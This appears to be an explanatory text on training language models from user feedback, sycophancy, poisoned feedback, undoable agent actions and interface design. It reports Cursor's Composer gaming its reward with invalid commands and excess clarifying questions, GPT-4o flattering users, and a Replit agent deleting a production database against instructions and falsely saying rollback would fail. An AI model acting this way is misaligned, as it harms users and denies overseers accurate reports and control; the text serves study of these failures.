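Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof also used. About 27% were first requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% returned to an earlier request and added feedback, such as a clarification or complaint, and 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.3% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages contained feedback on an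 earlier attempt.

Users don't respond to many answers, and developers have to decide how to label these. Suppose users like 900 of 1,000 answers, copy a tenth of the ones they like and never copy the others. They leave 910 answers uncopied, including 810 they liked. If developers label every uncopied answer as disliked, 89% of those labels will be wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats a copy as depending on two separate factors, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user reacted at all. Labelling silence as approval would be no safer, because many failures are invisible.

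### Self-distillation from users' replies

In distillation, developers train one model (the "student") to match the probabilities of another (the "teacher"). *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the same model in both roles. The model is the teacher after it has read the user's reply and the student before. The method needs no ratings and no separate model to judge the answers.

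1. The model answers a request, or the developers take an answer from old logs.
2. The user replies. Without a reply there is no signal.
3. The developers add the reply to the original request, with a note that this is a future message the model should use as guidance.
4. The model does not write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the old one.
5. For each token, the developers compare the new probability with the original one.
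6. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of tokens that became less likely.

The comparison in step 5 is a log-ratio:

Aᵢ = ln(p′ᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i given the conversation and the answer so far, and p′ᵢ is its probability when the prompt also contains the user's reply.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.2 when the complaint is added to the prompt. The log-ratio is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.70 to 0.77, its log-ratio would be +0.10, and training would reinforce it slightly. A token whose probability is unchanged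 has a log-ratio of 0 and contributes nothing to the update.

One update moves the comma's probability only part of the way to 0.2. If the only alternative was to stop after "YES", and training adjusted the two raw scores directly with a step size of 0.1, the probability would fall from 0.60 to about 0.58. Over many updates, the model's first answers move towards those it would have given if it had received the complaint in advance.

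An unrelated reply has little effect. When the user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios for the email were close to zero throughout. But when the user asked for a friendly email and then asked for it to be rewritten in a formal tone, the method strongly penalised words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The method does not separately test whether a reply points out an error or states a new wish.

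It also depends on how well the model uses the reply. A model that ignores a correct explanation, as many did in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, has nothing useful to distil. If a model instead accepts a mistaken objection, it would lower the probability of its own correct answer, and training would then make that answer less likely for all users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. In these conversations, users replied to about 50,000 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3. The last column shows the results of a separate run on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

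| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

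The 4B model improved most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding, about an eighth of its original score. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another language model to judge which answer is better, so a higher score can reflect a better tone or format. MMLU-Pro has fixed correct answers, and no model gained more than 0.8 points on it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models learned to follow instructions and write in a preferred style than that they made fewer factual errors.

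### Learning from dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints mainly to find bad answers. In the full WildFeedback data, automatic labels marked 12% of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. A method that learns from satisfied users would therefore have much less data.

DRIFT pairs each answer a user disliked with a new answer from the model in training. To write the new answer, the model sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

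−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the new answer, y⁻ is the disliked one, π is the current model, π₀ is a frozen copy, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the new answer becomes more likely relative to the disliked one. After each round, the model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Self-distillation gives every token its own signal, whereas DRIFT compares whole answers and simply assumes that the new one is better.

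Before the first round, the researchers trained on 491 pairs in which a user had disliked one answer and then liked its revision.

| Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| After two rounds of DRIFT on all the data | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

DRIFT accounts for most of the improvement on WildBench, which consists of difficult requests from real users. On AlpacaEval, the 491 pairs had already produced most of the length-adjusted gain. The remaining rise in the plain win rate probably comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer.

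It is also unclear how much the users contributed. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. The best gains on WildBench were 2.3 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for a 14B model, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 points after training on real user dissatisfaction. In another test, the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, and the results were only slightly worse. Much of the benefit may come from steering the model away from weak answers, whether a user or another model identifies them.

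### Whether the feedback is too noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concluded that users' follow-up messages were a noisy training signal. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old requests, some taking the user's complaint into account and others using only the original request. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. Each training set contained 20,000 conversations, and GPT-4 scored the results. The scores below are for training data from WildChat.

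| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same kind of request, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint produced the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with one follow-up each, but the worst scores of any new training data on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before retraining. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow those requests less closely.

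This explanation fits a finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who reject the view that such feedback is inherently noisy. They used a language model to screen real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. The rest of the feedback was about one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. That feedback is accurate but applies only to the person who gave it, so a model trained to satisfy the request from the start would leave out the cheese for everyone.

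Some of the noise also comes from the software that detects feedback. When Liu and colleagues checked their automatic classifier against 109 fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

The later, more favourable studies measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, but did not train a model on it. They also found that model judges often overlook the repairs, which could have hidden some of the benefit in earlier work. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answers in response to users' messages, and removed every rewrite that a scoring model rated below the original. They then trained Llama to prefer the remaining rewrites, taking into account a summary of each user's preferences. The trained model was better at personalisation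 and following instructions than one trained on rewrites that ignored the feedback. But the evaluation partly measured whether answers suited a particular user, so a personal wish counted as useful information.

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that feedback can improve correctness. Training on feedback about wrong solutions to mathematics problems raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the feedback came from simulated users. Human annotators had identified where each solution went wrong, and the simulated users pointed to that step without giving the answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn from accurate error reports, but real users also object to correct steps.

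The disagreement is therefore partly about method. Liu and colleagues trained the models to imitate complete answers that addressed every kind of complaint, while the more successful methods filtered the feedback or compared answers. Jin and colleagues found filtering essential. In the self-distillation experiments, replacing filtered conversations with random ones reduced every gain for the 8B model and turned a gain of 1.5 points in mathematics and coding into a loss of 0.6. No experiment has yet applied all these methods to the same feedback and scored the results against verified answers.

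### Cursor's training on live feedback

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on the behaviour of its customers. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

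0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. This is the same kind of threshold as in Chow's rule, but the model learns it from users' reactions and needs no separate confidence score.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The model had mainly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Feedback on earlier suggestions had helped it anticipate which new ones users would reject. Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of validity, because a programmer can accept code and notice an error in it a week later.

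Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects reactions to the current version, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company does not give sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

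Training on live reactions also reinforced unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these cases never lowered the reward. Composer began to issue such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting these cases as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward Composer would have asked them more and more often. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward until the number of edits stabilised.

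### Approval instead of correctness

A user can approve of an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant. In an invented example, users ask about something they have misunderstood, and 40% give a thumbs-up when the assistant corrects them, compared with 70% when it agrees. If a thumbs-up gives a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down gives −1, the average reward is −0.2 for correcting the user and +0.4 for agreeing. Suppose the developers add a second reward of 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, with a weight of w for truth and 1 − w for approval. Correcting the user then has the higher total reward only if w is above about 0.23. Below that, training favours the false answer, even though the developers still reward truth.

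OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

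The tests before release did not prevent the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But that trial measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that rewarding approval was the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' positive reactions.

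OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that concerns about behaviour could in future block a release even if the metrics were good. The episode supports the use of checks that do not depend on users' approval, because the expert testers had noticed a problem that the ratings did not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the new checks are enough. In tests by Huang and Zhang, GPT-5 mini, a later OpenAI model, still often changed its judgement when users stated the opposite opinion.

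### Malicious feedback

Some users deliberately try to teach a model something false or harmful. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a controlled test in which training on preferences made a model favour invented facts, so such training can change what a model states as well as its style. The researchers placed the false examples directly in the training data, so the result is an upper limit on what manipulated feedback could achieve.

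Even without a coordinated attack, praise can reward harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that some users in one dataset praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so the researchers concentrated on negative feedback. This could discourage appropriate refusals if users complained mainly about being refused, but fewer than 3% of answers in their samples were refusals, and answers that drew complaints were about as likely to be refusals as randomly chosen answers.

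Wang and colleagues tested their models after training on user dissatisfaction and found no increase in toxic answers or in compliance with harmful requests. But their data came from ordinary conversations, whereas an attacker would choose messages to exploit the method. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation does not distinguish sincere from hostile feedback. They suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply so that the model can discount a harmful request. For factual claims, developers can protect the model more directly by checking a proposed correction against an independent source before using it and limiting how much any one account contributes to the training data.

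### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on new examples can damage abilities that those examples do not require. This is known as catastrophic forgetting, and the fall in Qwen3-4B's mathematics and coding score may be a mild case.

The training method affects how much of its existing ability a model loses. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the WildFeedback conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Self-distillation on the same conversations left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. However, part of the damage from imitation came from the quality of the answers, since older models had written them and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The comparison therefore does not isolate forgetting.

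A second experiment tested whether a model loses earlier preferences as it learns new ones. Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise, with 500 interactions for each. Its adherence to the earlier preferences remained strong as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 both played the user and judged the answers. The preferences concerned style, so the result may not carry over to facts or skills.

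Developers can also limit how far a model moves from its earlier version. DPO uses a frozen copy of that version as a reference point, and some methods add an explicit penalty for departing from it. Cursor trains Composer almost entirely on reactions to its current version, partly because older data make it easier to push a behaviour too far. Even with these precautions, developers still need a regression test on unrelated tasks, which is how Kleine Buening and colleagues found the loss in mathematics and coding.

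### Updates that break users' expectations

Users learn where a system makes mistakes and check those cases, but retraining can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and an experienced user recognises the type of case it gets wrong and corrects all 100 errors. Retraining fixes 60 of those errors but introduces 40 new ones in types of case the old model got right. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the user still checks only the cases she learned to distrust. She corrects the 40 old errors that remain and misses the 40 new ones, whereas before the update she caught every error.

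Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate update can reduce how well a person and a system perform together. They measured an update's compatibility with users' experience, for example as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model got 900 cases right and the new one gets 860 of those right, compatibility is 95.6%. They then added a penalty to the training loss for new errors on such cases. In tests on three classification tasks, this made updates more compatible but sometimes less accurate.

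An average score cannot replace this measure, because 60 repairs and 40 new errors raise the average as much as 20 repairs and no new errors. A company that releases a model every few hours, as Cursor can, also gives its users little time to learn a version's weaknesses. Releasing in stages can catch some problems earlier. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant Copilot, and puts each through offline tests, use by its own staff and a live comparison. But the GPT-4o update passed similar stages, so these checks help only if someone measures the behaviour that changed.

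Developers can also tell users what has changed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. The user in the example needs to know which kinds of cases the model now handles less reliably, so a notice that it is 2 points more accurate would be little help. The developers can identify those cases for her only if they have compared the two versions case by case.

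## Weighing prevention against later correction

A team with limited time and money has to divide its effort between withholding doubtful predictions and correcting wrong ones after delivery. The two approaches use different information and miss different errors.

| | Anticipation | After-the-fact correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The request and the model's internal state | The same, plus the user's reaction and the consequences |
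| Delay | Held outputs arrive late, including valid ones | Outputs arrive at once, but an error stands until someone notices it |
| Effort | Someone checks every flagged output | Someone notices, reports and repairs each error |
| Irreversible harm | A successful check prevents it | Repair comes too late |
| Errors missed | Those the system makes with high confidence | Those nobody notices |

Combining prevention with later correction helps most when the two miss different errors. The assistant's score did not flag the mistake about Lena Hoffmann's meeting, but the employee could see it as soon as she looked at her calendar. Repeated sampling can flag an invented birthday, which few users would spot. Both methods can miss a popular misconception, since the user may believe it too.

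### The costs in the running example

Suppose each check counts as 1 unit of loss, an error that someone repairs after delivery as 5, and an error that nobody repairs as 20. The 5 units include the user's effort and any harm done before the repair. As before, 100 of 1,000 outputs are invalid, and the detector flags 150, of which 60 are invalid. Reviewers catch 48 of the 60 and approve the other 12, which the team never revisits.

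Users signal 21% of the remaining delivered errors, and the team repairs every error they signal. The costs are invented. The 21% comes from the chatbot conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, so it only illustrates the effect of a low signaling rate.

| Policy | Checks | Repaired errors | Unrepaired errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correction alone | 0 | 21 | 79 | 1,685 |
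| Anticipation alone | 150 | 0 | 52 | 1,190 |
| Both | 150 | 8 | 44 | about 1,070 |

In the table, "repaired" errors are those repaired after delivery. In this example, anticipation saves much more than correction, mainly because users do not report 79 of 100 errors. Adding correction to anticipation still saves about 120 units.

If users signalled 90% of errors, correction alone would cost 650 (90 × 5 + 10 × 20). Prevention and correction together would also cost 650, so adding prevention would save nothing. This assumes the team never revisits the 12 errors its reviewers approved. If the team reopened those cases when users objected, the combined cost would fall to about 490. A reviewer's approval should therefore not stop a user from reporting an error.

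If the harm cannot be undone, a repaired error costs 20, the same as an unrepaired one. Correction alone then costs 2,000, as much as doing nothing, and adding it to anticipation leaves the total at 1,190. The team might still want the reports as data for preventing later errors, a benefit these totals omit.

The calculation also assumes that users notice errors equally often whether or not the detector would have flagged them. The 40 errors the detector misses may be harder to notice, because many of them are confident and fluent. If users signalled only 10% of those 40, the total cost of using detection and correction together would be 1,130, and correction would save half as much as before. To know what correction adds, a team therefore has to measure the signal rate among unflagged outputs.

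Anticipation costs more if users have to wait for reviews. If each of the 150 delays cost as much as a check, anticipation alone would cost 1,340. That is still less than the cost of correction alone at a signal rate of 21%, but more than twice its cost at 90%.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

These totals compare policies for a whole batch, but an assistant also has to decide what to do in each case. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to make this decision and applies it in LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

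Horvitz assigns a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is, to acting and not acting, both when the user wants the action and when the user doesn't. The assistant weights each utility by its probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. With only two options, acting is better when the probability that the user wants the action is above

p\* = L / (L + B)

where L is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want it, and B is the utility gained by acting when the user does. The threshold rises with the harm from an unwanted action and falls with the benefit of a wanted one.

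Asking adds a third option. The following utilities are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the assistant can't ask the user, it should act when p is above 62.5%. Asking rarely gives the best possible outcome but avoids the worst one, so an assistant that can ask should do nothing when p is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and act when it is above 89%.

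An undo button lowers the threshold for acting without asking because it makes unwanted actions less harmful. If it raises the utility of an unwanted appointment from 0 to 0.6, the threshold falls from 89% to 67%. But the user has to notice the appointment before she can undo it. If she notices only 21% of unwanted appointments and the rest still have a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.126 and the threshold falls only to 87%, so the undo button does little to justify acting without asking.

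Horvitz points out that the utilities also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help may do more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut could also choose when to offer help and how much to do. Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before they opened the scheduling function. They generally took longer over longer messages, though not in direct proportion, so LookOut based its waiting time on the message's length. When it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. This partial answer could save the user some work without creating an entry she would have to delete.

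Horvitz does not report an experiment comparing these decisions with simpler rules. The method needs accurate probability estimates. If LookOut assigned a 95% probability to messages that led to an appointment only 70% of the time, it would act when, given the utilities in the table, it should ask.

### Confirm, offer alternatives, delay, undo or edit

The same considerations can guide a designer's choice of interface.

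| Interface | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A wrong action would be costly or irreversible | The user may approve it without reading |
| Alternatives | The request has a few likely meanings | The list may omit the right one |
| Delay | The action will soon become irreversible, such as sending an email | The user may not look before the time runs out |
| Undo | The result is easy to see and reverse | The user may notice too late |
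| Editing | The output is mostly right | Repairs may take longer than doing the task by hand |

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines for designers, eight of which correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. For cases where the system may be wrong, the guidelines include making unwanted help easy to dismiss, making outputs easy to edit or recover from, and having the system ask or do less when it is uncertain about the user's goal.

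These recommendations can conflict. Asking for confirmation before every action reduces unwanted actions but slows down wanted ones. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist and says designers will have to make trade-offs between them. Designers can use Horvitz's method to make these trade-offs if they can estimate the utilities.

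Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) gives product teams similar advice. In one example, a running app detects that the user is in position for a scheduled run. Google PAIR recommends asking whether to start the timer instead of starting it automatically. Asking makes sense if an unwanted recording would spoil the user's statistics. But a runner who has already put her phone away might prefer an automatic start and an easy way to delete mistaken recordings.

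Google PAIR rates the risk of error as higher when the user is new to the task, short of time or multitasking. Such users are less able to double-check an output, so a design that relies on them to notice mistakes afterwards is risky. Handing control back to the user can also be dangerous, for example if a navigation system stops giving directions in heavy traffic. The user then needs to know what is happening, what to do next and how to do it.

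Correcting a system can take too much work even when users can fix every error. Microsoft warns that repeated corrections may take users more effort than doing the task themselves, and suggests disabling a feature that needs frequent correction or letting users turn it off. For example, if entering an appointment by hand takes 30 seconds, checking a proposed one takes 5, and fixing a wrong one takes another 50, the feature saves time only when fewer than half of its proposals are wrong. If fixing one took 100 seconds, the limit would be a quarter.

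### What tests of the guidelines measured

Amershi and colleagues had 49 specialists in interface design look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, the researchers counted 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. This shows that designers can apply the guidelines to many kinds of product, but not that following them reduces errors or helps products recover from more of them.

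In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) asked potential users to read descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed a particular guideline and one that did not, and choose which they would prefer to use. Each guideline had its own survey, and the surveys discussed below each had about 60 valid responses.

| Product feature | Share who preferred the product with it |
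|---|---|
| A button to dismiss suggested slide layouts | 92% |
| The ability to change a layout after choosing it | 93% |
| A list of possible words when autocomplete is unsure | 94% |
| An explanation of a suggested chart | 98% |

Participants particularly valued control. For editable layouts, the guideline accounted for about 32% of the variation in how much control people said they would feel. But participants only read about the products, and the side-by-side comparison drew attention to the missing feature. When actually using the products, some people might find a list of words more distracting than an occasional wrong completion.

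Nearly everyone wanted the explanation, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can increase overreliance. The surveys support giving users ways to dismiss and edit outputs, but designers cannot use them to estimate how many errors those controls would help repair.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined 194 guideline statements from Apple, Google and Microsoft. They placed 26 in a category about errors, with separate groups for design before an error occurs and for handling it afterwards. They described many of the 194 as aspirational and called for research on whether companies follow them.

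### Checking an agent's actions afterwards

The choice between prevention and correction matters more when a system can act, such as a language-model agent that can change files, update a database or send messages. A user asked to approve a database command may not understand it, but she can see afterwards that the wrong customers are missing from a list.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people should often check the result of a language model's action instead of approving the action in advance. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. To make checking afterward safer, they propose letting users undo actions and limiting the damage from actions that users cannot undo. GoEX is their software for running the model's actions with both protections.

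GoEX offers two forms of undo, reversal and versioning. In reversal, the model writes a second command to cancel the first, such as deleting a database row it has just added. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the second command may be wrong. Versioning makes it possible to restore the earlier state. For databases, GoEX leaves the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. For files, it uses Git, a program that records successive versions.

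Versioning gives stronger guarantees but can slow down a database or take up a lot of storage. A provisional database change combines prevention with correction, because the user sees the result before it becomes permanent.

Even a simple reversal can go wrong. A message sent in Slack, a workplace chat service, can be reversed by deleting it, but the delete command might also require the number of messages to delete, and a wrong number could remove other people's messages. For databases, GoEX can test a reversal in an isolated environment. The model creates a small imitation of the database, and GoEX runs the action and its reversal there to check whether the reversal undoes the action. However, the model writes the action, the reversal and the imitation, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three.

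For requests to online services, GoEX records whether each reversal worked and uses the result next time. Patil and colleagues say this lets the model be wrong at most once, but they acknowledge that it gives no guarantee. Even one failure may be unacceptable if it destroys the only copy of a file. Developers who need a guarantee can approve a list of reversible actions in advance and restrict the model to those.

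Some actions cannot be reliably undone. Once the short period for recalling an email has passed, an assistant can apologise to the wrong recipient but cannot undo the disclosure. GoEX therefore limits damage by restricting access. For example, a user can let an assistant read her email but not send any. GoEX can also limit login credentials to the services named in the request, so an assistant asked to send a Slack message cannot access the user's bank account. It could still send the wrong message to the wrong colleague, because this restriction controls only which services it can use.

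A reversible action can also become harder to undo over time. Patil and colleagues warn that feedback may arrive after other work depends on the mistake. Suppose the office assistant moves Hoffmann's meeting on Monday, and on Tuesday she books a train to fit the new time. If the employee presses "undo" on Wednesday, the assistant can restore the calendar entry, but Hoffmann still has the wrong ticket. Grouping related actions and saving the state before each group can make it easier to reverse all the changes within the system, but not what people have done elsewhere.

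Patil and colleagues accept that checking the result is not always best. For example, they say it may be better to check the process behind an audit report. A report that finds no irregularities looks the same whether the auditor examined every account or none. They also suggest dry runs, in which a service shows what an action would change without carrying it out. Users could then judge a visible result while they can still prevent the action.

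Their paper describes a design and working software but reports no experiment on how often users notice a wrong result or how often the model writes a correct reversal. The case for checking afterwards is therefore strongest for actions whose results are easy to inspect and that can be reversed without relying on the model.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the production database that held his app's live records. He had told the agent not to make changes without his permission. He also received a message from the agent that a rollback could not restore the data, but when he tried one, it worked.

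The requirement to ask permission existed only as an instruction to the agent, so nothing stopped it from acting without permission. The agent's wrong statement about the rollback could have turned a recoverable error into a permanent loss if Lemkin had believed it and rebuilt the database from scratch. An interface can reduce this risk by showing the available backups directly, so the user does not have to rely on the agent's account of them.

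Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. An agent can then make mistakes in a test copy without touching live records. Later experiments by Liang and colleagues give another reason to enforce such limits outside the model. Agents that had saved a user's request to skip minor confirmations also skipped necessary checks before high-stakes actions.
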